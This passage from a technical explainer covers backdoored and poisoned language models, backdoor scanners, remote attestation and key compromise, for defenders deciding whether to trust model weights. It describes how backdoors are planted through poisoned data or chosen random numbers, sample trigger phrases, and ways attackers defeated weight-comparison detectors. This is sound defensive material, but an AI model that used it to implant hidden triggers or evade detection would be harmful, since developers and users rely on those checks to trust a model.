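In the second case, the company can replace the copy without finding out why it differs. It needs the reason only if it wants to rely on answers the copy has given since 1 November, and it may never find the publisher's exact settings. In the third case, the exact match counts against the copy, because it shows that the copy came from an original the company can no longer trust.

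## Testing weights whose history is in doubt

A hash recorded before an intrusion shows whether anyone has changed a weight file since. But the developer may have no such record, or the intruder may have reached the training system before the developer signed anything. In the second case, a matching hash shows only that the file hasn't changed since it was signed, and the intruder may have altered it before then. In either case, the developer can go back to an earlier checkpoint (a copy of the weights saved during training), retrain the model from the beginning, or test the suspect weights and decide whether to keep them.

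| Choice | Main cost | What has to be true |
|---|---|---|
| Return to a checkpoint | Repeating all the training since then | The intrusion began later, nobody altered the saved copy, and the data still to come are clean |
| Retrain from the beginning | A whole training run | The data, code, random numbers and training machines are all sound |
| Test the suspect weights | Much less computing than training | The tests can find the kind of backdoor this intruder would plant |

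### How little poisoned data an attacker needs

An intruder who can't write to the weights may still be able to plant a backdoor by adding documents to the training data, an attack called data poisoning. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, measured how many documents this takes. They trained 72 language models from scratch, ranging from 600 million to 13 billion weights, and mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the data. The backdoor made a model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase and write normally otherwise.

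Training on 250 poisoned documents was enough to implant the backdoor at every model size tested, but 100 were too few. The largest models trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, yet needed no more poisoned documents. For the 13-billion-weight model, 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text.

The figure of 250 documents applies only to training a model to produce gibberish, which is easy to measure but useful to an attacker mainly for sabotage. In smaller experiments, Souly and colleagues also trained models to switch from English to German, or to comply with harmful requests, after a trigger. The number of poisoned examples again mattered much more than their share of the data. But these results don't establish that 250 documents could teach a model something subtler, such as writing code with hidden flaws, or that the number stays the same for models much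 larger than 13 billion weights.

### Poison that survives a return to a checkpoint

Suppose an attacker has spread 250 poisoned documents evenly through the training data, and the developer goes back to a checkpoint saved 40% of the way through. By that point, the model had already trained on about 100 of them. If the developer resumes training on the same data, the model will train on the other 150 and the backdoor will come back, so the developer will have paid to repeat 60% of the training run without removing it.

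If the developer first removes the remaining poisoned documents, the total stays at about 100, which was too few to create a backdoor in the gibberish experiments. But with 500 poisoned documents, a checkpoint from the halfway point has already been trained on 250 and may contain a working backdoor.

Returning to a checkpoint from before the poisoning isn't enough if the training data still contains the poisoned examples. Souly and colleagues took a public checkpoint from halfway through the training of Pythia, an openly documented model with 6.9 billion weights. After they briefly trained it further on a mixture that included poisoned examples, a language-switching backdoor worked almost every time.

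They then trained on only clean data for at least 1,700 more steps. The backdoor faded slowly, at a rate that depended on how the poison had been mixed in. One version faded faster than another at first but was stronger after 3,000 steps. A developer therefore can't assume that a fixed amount of clean training is enough. Microsoft's *detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) also cites earlier Anthropic work in which several kinds of safety training failed to remove backdoors.

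### What retraining requires

Retraining removes anything an intruder wrote directly into the weights, but it reproduces whatever came in through the data. If the developer recorded hashes of the dataset when collecting it, they can show that nobody has changed it since, but not that the documents were harmless to begin with, because much training data comes from public websites that attackers can edit.

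Finding poisoned documents by hand is hard. If every document were as long as the average poisoned one, the 13-billion-weight model's training text would contain about 155 million documents. A reviewer would have to read about 1.9 million of them, chosen at random, for a 95% chance of finding at least one of the 250 poisoned ones. The reviewer would easily recognise gibberish but might miss a plausible document with a slightly wrong answer.

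*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) showed that a dishonest trainer can plant a backdoor in some simple models by choosing the random numbers used in training, even with the right data and the right algorithm. A developer who pays another company to retrain a model should supply these numbers, or have several parties generate them jointly so that one honest party is enough to keep them random. The company could also prove mathematically that it trained the model correctly, but producing the proof takes considerably more computation than the training itself.

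### What 10,000 clean answers establish

Testing is much cheaper. Suppose a tester sends the suspect model 10,000 prompts, chosen at random from ordinary use, and finds nothing wrong with any of the answers. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of this result is (1 − p)^10,000. Setting that equal to 5% gives

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/10,000) ≈ 0.0003.

The tester can be 95% confident that the model fails on less than about 0.03% of prompts like these, but the attacker will send a different kind of prompt.

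Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, describes a small model that names capital cities correctly even when the user suggests a wrong one, but agrees with the user if the prompt begins "Quartz ledger:". If one ordinary prompt in a billion contained that phrase, 10,000 test prompts would have a 1 in 100,000 chance of including it. The tester would need three billion prompts for a 95% chance.

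Guessing the trigger phrase is no easier. Khilar's main model has a vocabulary of 49,152 tokens, the units into which it splits text, so there are about 119 trillion possible three-token triggers. The tester may not need the whole trigger, which helps somewhat. Microsoft found that part of a trigger often sets off the backdoor, and in some models a single token does. But the tester still has to recognise the misbehaviour, which is easy when the model produces gibberish and hard when it gives a plausible wrong answer.

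Some triggers aren't phrases. *You Are the Trigger* (2026) cites backdoors that respond to several short strings scattered through a conversation, and one that activates when somebody fine-tunes the model (trains it further for a particular task). A company that tests a model and then fine-tunes it would have to test it again.

It still makes sense to start with ordinary tests, because they quickly expose changes that affect common requests. At Prime Intellect, 100 harmful prompts were enough to distinguish the substituted model from the original.

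### Backdoors with a proof that testers can't find them

Goldwasser, Kim, Vaikuntanathan and Zamir proved that even a more ingenious tester could not find some backdoors. Their 2022 paper concerns classifiers, which are models that sort inputs into categories, such as one that approves or refuses loans for a bank.

The first construction uses digital signatures. The altered classifier checks whether small details of the input, such as the last digits of the loan amount, contain a valid signature made with the attacker's key. If they do, the classifier gives the answer the attacker wants. Otherwise, it behaves exactly like the original. A tester would have to forge a signature to find even one input on which the two differ. Seeing a few working triggers doesn't help the tester make another.

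This backdoor is "black-box" undetectable, meaning nobody can find it by sending inputs and looking at the answers. The guarantee doesn't cover a tester who can read the weights and might notice the part that checks the signature. "White-box" undetectability is much stronger. Even with all the weights and the training data, no efficient program can tell a backdoored model from an honestly trained one noticeably better than by guessing. Goldwasser and colleagues built backdoors of this kind for two simple types of network.

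| Construction | What the tester can see | Models covered | What has to be hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signature-based | Answers only | Any classifier | Forging a signature |
| Random Fourier features | Weights and training data | Simple networks that learn from random features of the input | Certain lattice problems |
| Random ReLU network | Weights and training data | Networks with one hidden layer of random units | Finding a faint pattern hidden in random data |

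Modern language models have many layers and don't fit either white-box case. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) explains that the proofs need a single layer with weights drawn from a known random distribution, which sets a clear standard for an honest model. *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (2024) extends the idea to language models, but relies on a way of scrambling programs that is still far too slow to use.

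*Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) goes further in one respect, constructing backdoored models so statistically similar to honest ones that even unlimited computing power would barely help a tester. The networks can have many layers, but the first must be a fixed random matrix that compresses the input, and the later layers must respond to changes in a tightly controlled way. The backdoor lets its owner find very different inputs that the model treats as nearly the same, which could hide a dangerous item from a detection system but wouldn't make a chatbot obey a secret phrase. Bogdanov and colleagues also point out that, in the 2022 Fourier construction, an outsider without the key can manipulate the model at least as well as the attacker can with it.

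These proofs rule out any general test that would certify every model as clean. For someone with the weights of an ordinary language model, they are more a warning than a demonstrated threat.

### The 2026 lattice results

The Fourier construction depends on the difficulty of problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Anthropic's November 2026 quantum algorithm attacks some lattice problems, so it could in principle have undermined the proof.

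It doesn't appear to have done so. The algorithm works on structured lattices, which have extra algebraic regularity that speeds up encryption, while the proof relies on lattices in general. According to IT-Administrator's *Anthropic rüttelt an Post-Quanten-Kryptografie*, the cryptographers who reviewed the work reported no new attack on unstructured lattices and thought some of the other results strengthened the theory behind them. The Block's *'A complete nothingburger'* (2026) reports that Anthropic also became more confident in unstructured lattices. Other recent attacks, which run on ordinary computers and build on OpenAI's refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, also concern structured lattices.

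Vaikuntanathan, one of the four people behind the 2022 constructions, told NPR that the quantum attack would matter only if quantum computers larger than the Earth existed. The random ReLU construction doesn't use lattices. The signature-based one works with any secure signature method, so an attacker could avoid a method that looked weak.

### If the attacker could only supply data

Investigators who establish what the intruder could reach may be able to rule out the worst cases. Kaneko (2026) proves in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* that an attacker who works only through the labels of poisoned examples can't hide the rule that triggers the backdoor the way a cryptographic key hides a secret. The model learns the rule from those examples, so a defender who has the weights and as many labelled examples as the attacker used can repeat the process and recover the rule. If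 the rule is too hard to learn from examples, the attacker can't install it this way.

In Kaneko's experiments on four language models with 7 to 9 billion weights, the attacker's and defender's success rose together when the rule was easy, but neither did better than chance when it was cryptographically hard.

However, the defender needs examples of prompts that set off the backdoor. These might come from the poisoned documents, if someone finds them, or from logs after an attack. The proof also doesn't cover an intruder who wrote to the weights or controlled the random numbers, so it helps to find out whether a stolen password gave access to only the data store or to the training machines as well.

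### Removing a backdoor without finding it

It may be possible to disable a backdoor that nobody can detect. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest adding random noise to each input and combining the model's answers, in the hope of destroying the hidden signal. The defender must know roughly how large the attacker's changes to the input are. An attacker who knows how much noise to expect can prepare for it, and enough noise to defeat every attacker might make the model useless.

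*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (2024) explores a way to get correct answers from a suspect program by asking it randomized questions in place of the real one. Suppose a program adds numbers modulo 100 but gives wrong answers on a random 15% of inputs. To calculate 37 + 45, the user picks a random number, such as 18, and asks for 37 + 18 and 45 − 18. The user then asks for the sum of the two answers, 55 + 27, and gets 82. All three answers are right about 61% of the time. By repeating the procedure with new random numbers and taking the most common result, the user can make an error very unlikely without learning which inputs are bad.

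The method needs questions whose answers can be worked out from the answers to random questions. Arithmetic has this property, but a request to summarise a contract does not obviously have it. *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (2024) also proves a limit for a setting in which the attacker must work with a randomly chosen trigger. Defence is easier than learning the whole function when computing power is limited, but it becomes impossible for types of model rich enough that their workings can be hidden.

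For language models, the evidence is experimental. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) cites a training method that disturbs a model's internal activity while teaching it to behave well. The method removed backdoors more successfully in the models tested and did not require knowing the trigger, but it is not guaranteed to work on other models.

### Scanners, probes and weight comparisons

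Several recent methods are better at finding backdoors than ordinary prompts are. Microsoft's scanner tries to reconstruct the trigger from a language model. *TokenScanner* (2026) does something similar for adapters, small add-ons that change what an image generator produces. Khilar compares a fine-tuned model with the version it came from. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes probes that check a model's internal activity for signs that it has met a trigger.

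| Method | Detection | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's scanner | 36 of 41 models with fixed-response backdoors | 0 of 13 clean models |
| *TokenScanner* | 96.55% of backdoored adapters | 10.95% of clean adapters |
| Khilar's comparison | A word from the trigger in 14 of 14 models | 0 of 6 clean models, in a separate test |
| Probes | Ranking score above 99% for triggered prompts | Depends on where the user sets the threshold |

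Researchers planted the backdoors in all these tests. Nobody knows how the rates would change against an attacker who wanted to avoid detection, and the few attempts to find out have had discouraging results.

Microsoft's scanner relies on a model's tendency to memorise the training examples used to implant a backdoor. It prompts the model to repeat fragments of its training data, picks out suspicious phrases and tests how each one affects the model's behaviour. A real trigger tends to draw the model's attention away from the rest of the prompt and make its answer unusually predictable. The scanner requires access to the weights but no prior information about what the backdoor does. In an earlier competition that Khilar cites, a search for triggers had a recall of about 0.16 out of 1, roughly the same as random sentences, so 36 out of 41 is a large improvement.

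The false-alarm figure is uncertain, because a scanner with a true rate of 21% would still have a 5% chance of raising no false alarms in 13 clean models. The scanner is also weaker when the backdoor has no fixed response. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* reports that the scanner found a working trigger in most, but not all, of six models that wrote insecure code. Some backdoored models also leak very little about the backdoor. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested the idea behind the scanner, though not the full program, on a model whose trigger was an obsessive tone about a fictional franchise. Only one of the 512 texts sampled from the model had anything to do with the backdoor.

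TokenScanner's false alarms would be a serious problem for a hub checking everything it hosts. If 10 of 1,000 adapters had backdoors, it would find nine or ten of them but also flag about 108 clean ones. It is more useful for narrowing down a search, because it ranked a trigger word first in 89.4% of cases, and someone can then test that word.

A probe's score is the chance that it rates a random triggered prompt as more suspicious than a random ordinary one. The probe in the original experiment scored well even though the examples used to build it didn't contain the trigger. But a probe can recognise a trigger only when a prompt contains it, so it can't clear a model before use. It makes more sense as an alarm on a model in use, though false alarms add up. If one prompt in a million contains a trigger and the probe flags 1% of ordinary prompts, staff will see about 10,000 false alarms for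 every real one.

Recognising a trigger doesn't necessarily help to disable it. *LLM Forensics* (2026) studied models with 1 and 8 billion weights that switched language after a trigger. It identified triggered prompts almost perfectly from the models' internal features, but the features it used did not necessarily control the switch.

### Comparing suspect weights with a trusted version

A developer who still has a trusted base model can examine how the suspect weights differ from it. Khilar's method does this without running the suspect model. It subtracts the base weights from the suspect weights and measures how strongly the difference acts on each token in the vocabulary. The raw scores are nearly useless, because any fine-tuning of the same base tends to affect the same tokens. Khilar therefore fine-tunes the base several times on clean data and looks for a token that scores unusually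 high in the suspect model compared with these clean versions. For the "Quartz ledger:" model, the top-ranked token was "ledger".

But the method has worked only on small models. Both models behind the 14 out of 14 result have fewer than 400 million weights. It raised no false alarms on six clean models, but that is consistent with a true false-alarm rate as high as 39%. The *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), which Khilar cites, comes from a research programme on detecting backdoors. It concluded that weight analysis works best on small models with trusted versions for comparison, and much less well on large, complex models.

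Khilar also tried to defeat the method, and succeeded. One kind of attacker avoided the parts of the model that the method reads, which cut the method's success to 0 out of 16. Another trained the model to keep the method's score low, and the method failed on both designs tested while the backdoor still worked perfectly. When Khilar restored all the weights the method examines to their original values, the backdoor still worked 97% of the time.

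The comparison also assumes the base model is clean. If the attacker poisoned the base, both versions contain the backdoor, and subtracting one from the other removes the evidence.

### How much a clean scan should count

Whether a clean result justifies keeping the weights depends on how likely a backdoor was before the scan. The table assumes the scanner never raises a false alarm. Its first column uses the 12% miss rate from Microsoft's test, and the second allows for an attacker who tried to evade the scanner.

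| Chance of a backdoor before the scan | After a clean scan that misses 12% | After a clean scan that misses half |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.6% | 2.6% |
| 50% | 11% | 33% |

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a working backdoor would cost a company $30 million, and that going back to a safe checkpoint and resuming on checked data would cost $2 million. Going back is worthwhile if the chance of a backdoor after a clean scan is above about 7%. If investigators have only a vague suspicion, a clean scan is enough to justify keeping the weights, even if the scanner misses half of all backdoors. If they know that an intruder could write to the weights, a clean scan isn't enough, even at the lower miss rate.

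The company can also reduce the possible loss by limiting how it uses the suspect weights. An attacker has to get the trigger into the model's input, which is easy with a public chatbot or an agent that reads web pages and email. It is much harder if the model only sorts the company's own archived records and can't act on what it reads, so the company might reasonably keep the suspect weights for that job while it trains a replacement for the others.

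## Checking which weights a running machine uses

A server's operator can check every hash in a model's folder and still serve answers from different weights. The program may load another copy, or an intruder may swap the file or change the weights in memory after the check. Customers who use a model over the internet, as Prime Intellect's did, have no file to check. Some hardware can give them signed evidence of what a machine has loaded, but without that evidence they have to judge the model by its answers.

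### How remote attestation works

Remote attestation usually relies on a trusted execution environment, an area that the processor isolates from the rest of the machine, including the owner's software. Intel and AMD sell server processors that can isolate a whole virtual machine (a simulated computer with its own operating system). Intel calls this feature TDX, and AMD calls it SEV-SNP.

Suppose a developer wants to run secret weights on a rented server. The developer has sent the weights encrypted and will release the decryption key only if the server passes a check.

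1. The protected virtual machine starts, and the processor hashes its initial memory. This hash is the measurement.
2. The developer sends a random number that it has never used before.
3. Software in the virtual machine generates a temporary key pair. It asks the processor for a report that includes the random number and a hash of the temporary public key.
4. The processor adds the measurement and the versions of its firmware (its built-in software), and signs the report with a key that only this chip should hold.
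5. The developer traces the signature back to the chipmaker's root key, checks the random number, and compares the measurement and versions with the values it accepts.
6. If everything matches, the developer encrypts the decryption key with the temporary public key and sends it.

The random number prevents the operator from reusing a report made before an intrusion. The temporary key prevents the operator from submitting another machine's report, because only the virtual machine that made the key can open the reply. A customer can run the same check before sending prompts.

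Intel leaves the choice of checks to whoever verifies the report. A provider's statement that its servers are "attested" therefore means little unless customers know which measurements and versions the verifier accepts. A matching measurement only identifies the software, so someone still has to review it.

### Making the report cover the weights

The measurement covers the virtual machine's initial memory, but the weights usually load later. A server can therefore produce a genuine report while running altered weights. The approved software can prevent this in several ways.

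- It can contain the expected hash of the weights and refuse to load any others. Changing that hash would change the measurement.
- It can hash the weights as it loads them and include the result in the report. The verifier then compares this hash with the developer's signed one.
- It can load only weights that the developer encrypted with a method that detects changes. The developer releases the decryption key only to this software.

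The software has to hash the same copy of the weights that it uses. If a graphics processor (GPU) runs the model, the GPU and its connection to the main processor need protection too. A report describes one moment, so to detect a later change in memory, the server would have to hash the weights again and produce a new report.

### Hashing weights on the GPU

Repeated checks are practical only if they are fast. Gan and Ghodsi (2025), in *Sentry*, found that an ordinary processor took up to 26 seconds to hash GPT2-XL, an 8.6-gigabyte model with 1.6 billion weights. At that rate, hashing a 100-gigabyte model would take about five minutes.

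The program Sentry hashes a model's weights on the GPU after loading them there. It divides them into blocks of 8,192 bytes, hashes many blocks at once and combines the results in a Merkle tree, the structure that transparency logs use. A model's layers are usually scattered across the GPU's memory. For GPT2-XL, copying them into one place before hashing took another 8.6 gigabytes of memory, while hashing them in place took 54 megabytes.

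Hashing in place on the GPU was 11 to 269 times as fast as hashing on the ordinary processor. The highest figure is for SHA3, which ordinary processors compute slowly. With SHA-256, which many processors have special instructions for, hashing on the same GPU was at most 30 times as fast. Signing the result took about 9 milliseconds. The largest model tested, GPT2-XL, is tiny by current standards. The developer has to publish a hash made with Sentry's method, since an ordinary SHA-256 hash of the file wouldn't match.

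Sentry can detect changes made on the hub, during the download or on the user's disk, but Gan and Ghodsi assume that the machine running the check is secure. Sentry therefore protects an operator from a bad file, but the operator's customers still have to trust the operator's claim that the check passed. Gan and Ghodsi suggest that trusted execution environments on GPUs could remove the need to assume the machine is secure.

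*Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* (Spoczynski and Melara, 2025), from Intel's research laboratory, proposes a design of this kind. It would hash the weights on a GPU inside the area that TDX protects, so a hardware report could cover the result. It requires trust in the processor and GPU but not in the host's operating system, storage or other customers. The design is for models over 100 gigabytes and processes those too large for the GPU's memory in pieces.

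Spoczynski and Melara put the hashing time at less than a millisecond per gigabyte. That is close to the theoretical limit, since a GPU that reads 3 terabytes a second needs a third of a millisecond just to read a gigabyte. Moving a gigabyte to the GPU over a 32-gigabyte-per-second connection takes about 31 milliseconds, so the check would add little to the loading time.

On current hardware, however, the design only speeds up hashing. Spoczynski and Melara list hardware attestation as a future feature that depends on TDX Connect, Intel's planned extension of TDX to GPUs. The design is also meant to stop an intruder from swapping the model file between hashing and loading, but their sample code hashes the file and then opens it again to load it, so an intruder could still make the swap. Sentry avoids this by hashing the copy already in the GPU's memory.

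### A proposal to sign every answer

A report made when a server starts doesn't show which weights produced a particular answer. *Cryptographic Attestation for AI Model Lifecycle* (Sharif, 2026) proposes that providers also sign each answer. Sharif submitted the draft as an individual to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops internet standards. It isn't a standard, and this version expired on 2 October 2026.

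In the proposal, the developer signs a hash of the weights. When starting a server, the provider signs a deployment record that contains this hash, a hardware attestation report and the public half of a new key for that server. The server uses its key to sign every answer, along with hashes of the prompt and the weights, the time, and a number it uses only once. A user can check the signature on an answer and follow the hashes back to the developer's signature.

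Server keys last for days or weeks, and a provider's root key lasts for years. A retired server key stays on the provider's public list for 30 days so that users can check recent answers. If someone steals a server key, the provider removes it from the list immediately, and users must reject every answer signed with it. This includes genuine answers from before the theft, because the rule has no cut-off date like the one Windows uses for programs.

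The signature proves only that someone used the server's key. A provider that kept the key in ordinary software could run a cheaper model and sign its answers with the hash of the advertised one. To rule this out, the hardware report has to show that approved software created the key, loaded the right weights and signs only what those weights produce. Sharif's deployment record has a place for a hardware report, but none of the draft's verification steps includes checking it. Without that check, the draft can be used to hold providers to their claims but not to establish which weights they used.

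### What a leaked attestation key allows

Hardware reports are only as reliable as the signing keys inside the processors. In *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) extracted such keys from Intel servers with all current security updates by observing the traffic between processor and memory. The equipment cost less than $1,000, although earlier work had put the price at about $170,000. Two similar attacks, WireTap and Battering RAM, targeted older servers, and Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) describes the newer research as an extension of WireTap.

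An attacker with a leaked key can sign a report containing any measurement, on any computer, without a protected area. A developer who relied on the report would send the attacker the key to its secret weights. A customer would send private prompts and might get answers from altered weights, along with apparently sound evidence that the weights were the right ones. Chuang and colleagues also ran AI programs without protection while passing NVIDIA's check, by presenting an NVIDIA GPU's attestation from a different computer as their own.

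An attacker needs physical access to extract a key this way, so the main suspects are the server's operator and anyone who had the processor earlier. Intel and AMD consider such attacks outside the scope of their products' protections. That is reasonable for customers who trust the data centre, but many use attestation so that they don't have to trust its operator. The Hacker News (2025) reported no evidence that anyone had used the attack outside research. This is only mildly reassuring, because an attestation report signed with a stolen key looks genuine.

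The attacker needs just one key that the verifier accepts. If a verifier accepts any of 100,000 processors, and each has a 1 in 100,000 chance that its key has leaked, the chance that at least one key has leaked is about 63%. If the verifier accepts only 20 individually listed processors, the chance falls to 0.02%. According to Chuang and colleagues, several operators are introducing such lists, or checks that a machine is in a secure data centre.

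### Readmitting patched machines

If a firmware flaw exposes a key, the chipmaker can often repair the flaw and give patched machines a different key. In AMD's older design, each chip had one fixed key, so a thief could install old, flawed firmware, extract the key and forge reports for any firmware version.

*Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (Shen and Qin, 2026) explains how SEV-SNP is supposed to prevent this. Each chip has a secret root seed, from which it derives a separate key for every firmware version. In simplified form, version 255 uses the seed itself, and each lower version requires one more round of hashing. Version 24 therefore needs 231 rounds and version 23 needs 232. Someone who steals the secret for version 23 can't reverse the hash to get the one for version 24. According to the IETF wiki, AMD issues a separate certificate for each combination of chip and firmware versions,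 so a verifier can refuse anything below 24.

AMD used attestation reports this way in February 2025, after Google researchers found that an administrator could load malicious microcode, the low-level code that controls a processor. Owners of its Milan processors had to install an update and restart. The attestation report then showed version 24 for one firmware component, so customers could confirm the repair without relying on the operator.

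Verifiers have to raise the minimum microcode version they accept after each new flaw. The repaired Milan machines had version 219, but AMD's *SEV-SNP Guest Stack Pointer Corruption Vulnerability* required at least 222 after another flaw that year. A machine readmitted in February could therefore fail the check by autumn.

Intel releases fixes for its systems in rounds, each with patches, new certificates and new data for verifiers. Intel's *Platform Security Guidance* dates three of these rounds to 13 May 2025, 12 August 2025 and 10 February 2026. Verifiers that request "early" data get the new requirements immediately, but by default they get them 12 months later. The February 2026 requirements don't become the default until 10 February 2027, so in December 2026 a verifier with default settings could still accept a machine without those fixes.

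Intel points out that cloud companies need this delay to patch all their machines, and that customers may have to accept outdated machines, within limits, to keep working. But a thief with a key from the old version can use it for as long as verifiers accept that version. A year's delay may be tolerable while nobody knows how to exploit a flaw, but it is much too long once someone has published a way to extract keys. Verifiers can avoid the delay by choosing the early data.

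After patching a machine and before sending it anything else, the developer should replace any of its secrets that an intruder could have read.

### Compromises that a patch can't repair

AMD's system of versions fails if someone obtains the root seed, because all the keys come from it. Shen and Qin extracted the seed from a Milan processor using only software, and reported their attacks to AMD in January and April 2026. Someone with the seed can calculate the key for any version, including one AMD has not yet released, so raising the minimum version doesn't help. Shen and Qin demonstrated the attack only on Milan, the first generation to support SEV-SNP. Some of the protections they recommend would require changes to the chip.

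A patch can't fix the Intel attack either. Intel told Chuang and colleagues that a microcode update can't change how its current processors encrypt memory. Even if Intel replaced a stolen key, someone with physical access could extract the new one in the same way.

| What an attacker has obtained | Does a patch restore trust? | What the verifier can do |
|---|---|---|
| The AMD key for one firmware version | Yes | Require a newer version |
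| An AMD chip's root seed | No | Reject that chip |
| An Intel key, by physical access | Not while the attacker can reach the machine | Accept only listed machines in secure buildings |
| The decrypted weights | No | Nothing that recovers the stolen copy |

The verifier may not know which chips to reject, because extracting a key may leave no visible trace. In *How to recover trust in Intel TDX platform*, a question on Intel's support forum, Elod raises the case of a second-hand processor whose key someone extracted months before the sale. Locking the server in a cage would only prevent another key theft. It would be safer to buy processors directly from a supplier that can account for where they have been, and to put only those on the list of accepted chips.

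### Testing a model through its interface

Customers without hardware evidence can compare a service's answers with those of a trusted reference copy. Large differences are easy to detect. In one test at Prime Intellect, refusals of harmful prompts fell from 98% to 1%. At those rates, a customer who sent five such prompts and raised an alarm if the service refused fewer than three would have about a 0.008% chance of a false alarm and about a 0.001% chance of missing a substituted model.

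Most differences are smaller, such as those that arise when a provider uses a quantized copy to save money. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) describes a more general comparison. Suppose a tester gets one answer to a prompt from the service and 99 from the reference model. The tester scores all 100 answers numerically and notes where the service's answer ranks. If both models are the same, every rank is equally likely. If the service's answers cluster near the top or bottom over many prompts, the models or their settings probably differ.

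The number of prompts needed depends mostly on the size of the difference. Suppose some feature appears in a share p of the reference model's answers and a share r of the service's. For a 5% chance of a false alarm and a 5% chance of a miss, a simple test needs about

n = 1.645² × (√(p(1 − p)) + √(r(1 − r)))² / (p − r)²

prompts. If the feature appears in 50% of genuine answers and 30% of a substitute's, 63 prompts are enough. But if the provider uses the substitute for only one request in ten, the overall rate falls just to 48%, and the tester needs about 6,800. A customer who repeated a test with a 5% false-alarm rate every hour would also get about one false alarm a day.

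*Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) examines several ways a provider can evade testing. Besides mixing the models, a provider can withhold details that would help a tester, such as the probability of each word, or recognise benchmark questions and send only those to the genuine model. The rank-based test therefore uses prompts that look like ordinary requests, which makes them harder to single out. A provider that knows a tester's account could still treat all requests from that account differently.

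A hidden instruction that the provider adds to every prompt can also cause a false alarm. All these comparisons require a trustworthy reference, which customers can't get if the developer keeps the weights secret.

### Recomputing a sample of answers

A verifier that has the trusted weights can learn more from each answer by repeating the calculation. A language model usually uses a random number to select each token. If the provider discloses the random numbers and settings, the verifier can run the prompt and answer through the trusted weights and check whether they produce the same token at each step. The verifier already has the whole answer, so it can check all the steps in one pass instead of generating the tokens one by one.

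Suppose this check always exposes an answer from the wrong weights. If a provider substitutes 1% of its answers, the verifier needs to recompute 299 randomly chosen answers for a 95% chance of finding a substituted one. The provider must commit to its answers before it learns which ones the verifier will check. Otherwise, it could prepare correct answers for only those. Sharif proposes signing every answer, which would provide that commitment.

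The check isn't always decisive. Two GPUs can round differently and occasionally select different tokens from the same weights, much as rounding can change the codes in quantized files. The verifier therefore has to tolerate a few mismatches, so a slightly altered model might pass. A backdoor in the authentic weights would also pass, because the verifier's copy would contain it too.

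## Keys and weights already in the field

A developer can replace a key or weight file on its own servers in minutes, but most systems that rely on the old one belong to other people, and some are offline or never receive updates. After a key change, an installed system can be in any of four states.

| Has the new key? | Still accepts the old key? | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | It works, and a thief with the old key can't deceive it |
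| Yes | Yes | It works, but the thief can deceive it |
| No | Yes | It rejects the owner's new files and accepts the thief's |
| No | No | It rejects everything |

An offline machine stays in the third state until someone reconnects it, and a device that never updates stays there permanently. If the owner withdraws the old key before the new one has spread, some systems will receive the withdrawal before the replacement and stop working. A computer with several lists of trusted keys can be in two states at once, depending on which program does the checking.

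### Two planned changes of the DNS root key

The domain name system's root key has changed twice, and both times the operators could see resolvers adopt the new key. Wessels and Arends (2026), who work for Verisign and ICANN, describe both changes.

The operators planned the first change of the root zone's key for October 2017. Shortly before, some resolvers had begun to report which trust anchors they held, but the reports were noisy. Some listed keys that the root zone had never used. Others seemed to contradict each other, listing the new key at one time and only the old key at another, perhaps because several resolvers shared an internet address. The operators postponed the change for a year while they studied the data. They also contacted software developers who had not added the new key to their code, and resolver operators who did not seem to have it. The change took place in October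 2018 and caused few disruptions.

The extra year did little harm because nobody had stolen the old key. If someone had, the operators would have had the same unreliable data, and the thief could have kept using the key while they studied it.

For the second rollover, the owner published the new key, KSK-2024, in January 2025. Its share of the signals rose sharply in February, when the 30-day hold-down ended and most resolvers accepted it. In both rollovers, adoption took about 500 days to pass 95%, and the two curves were nearly identical. Resolvers that don't update their trust anchors automatically need new software or an administrator's help, which probably explains the slow finish. If there were a million resolvers and 5% lacked the new key, 50,000 would fail once the owner stopped signing with the old one.

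Some resolvers also keep keys they should have dropped. About 3.5% of those sending signals still held KSK-2010, which ICANN revoked in 2019. A resolver could miss a revocation because it was switched off at the time, or because it reloads an old configuration file whenever it starts. The true share may be higher, since the figures include only resolvers with software recent enough to send signals.

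On 11 October 2026 the operators began signing the root's key list with KSK-2024 alone. JPRS's *ICANNが新KSKへの切り替え完了と、今後の予定を発表* (2026) reports that ICANN declared the change complete four days later and was assessing reports of trouble on some systems. Domain Brief reported no known major disruption, but an administrator had reported that mail servers running Ubuntu 22.04 or older could no longer look up signed domains, so email was piling up. The ASUS router that had only the old key failed for the same reason. Resolvers may reuse an old copy of the key list for up to two days, so an operator who saw no problems on the first day could still see them later.

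These results are the best an owner could expect in an emergency. The operators waited 21 months between publishing KSK-2024 and relying on it, and they don't plan to revoke the old key until 11 January 2027. If someone had stolen the old key in February 2025, the operators would have had to choose between leaving it in use and cutting off every resolver that hadn't yet accepted the new one.

### How eMudhra certified the wrong keys

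A real emergency began on 17 October 2026, six days after the root change. A researcher known as Wayne reported that anyone could work out the secret halves of eight intermediate keys belonging to eMudhra, an Indian certificate authority whose root keys the main browsers and operating systems trusted. To prove it, he signed a message with each key. Like other authorities, eMudhra used its root keys to certify intermediate keys, and signed customers' certificates with those. Six of the eight could certify websites, and two could certify software publishers. These were evidently the eight keys that the Go programming language blocked without at first giving a reason.

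eMudhra published its incident report on 10 November. According to Mahadik (2026), in *eMudhra security incident*, the fault occurred in a key ceremony on 30 April 2025, as follows.

1. Staff correctly generated 16 key pairs inside secure hardware. Eight used the elliptic-curve method ECDSA and eight used RSA.
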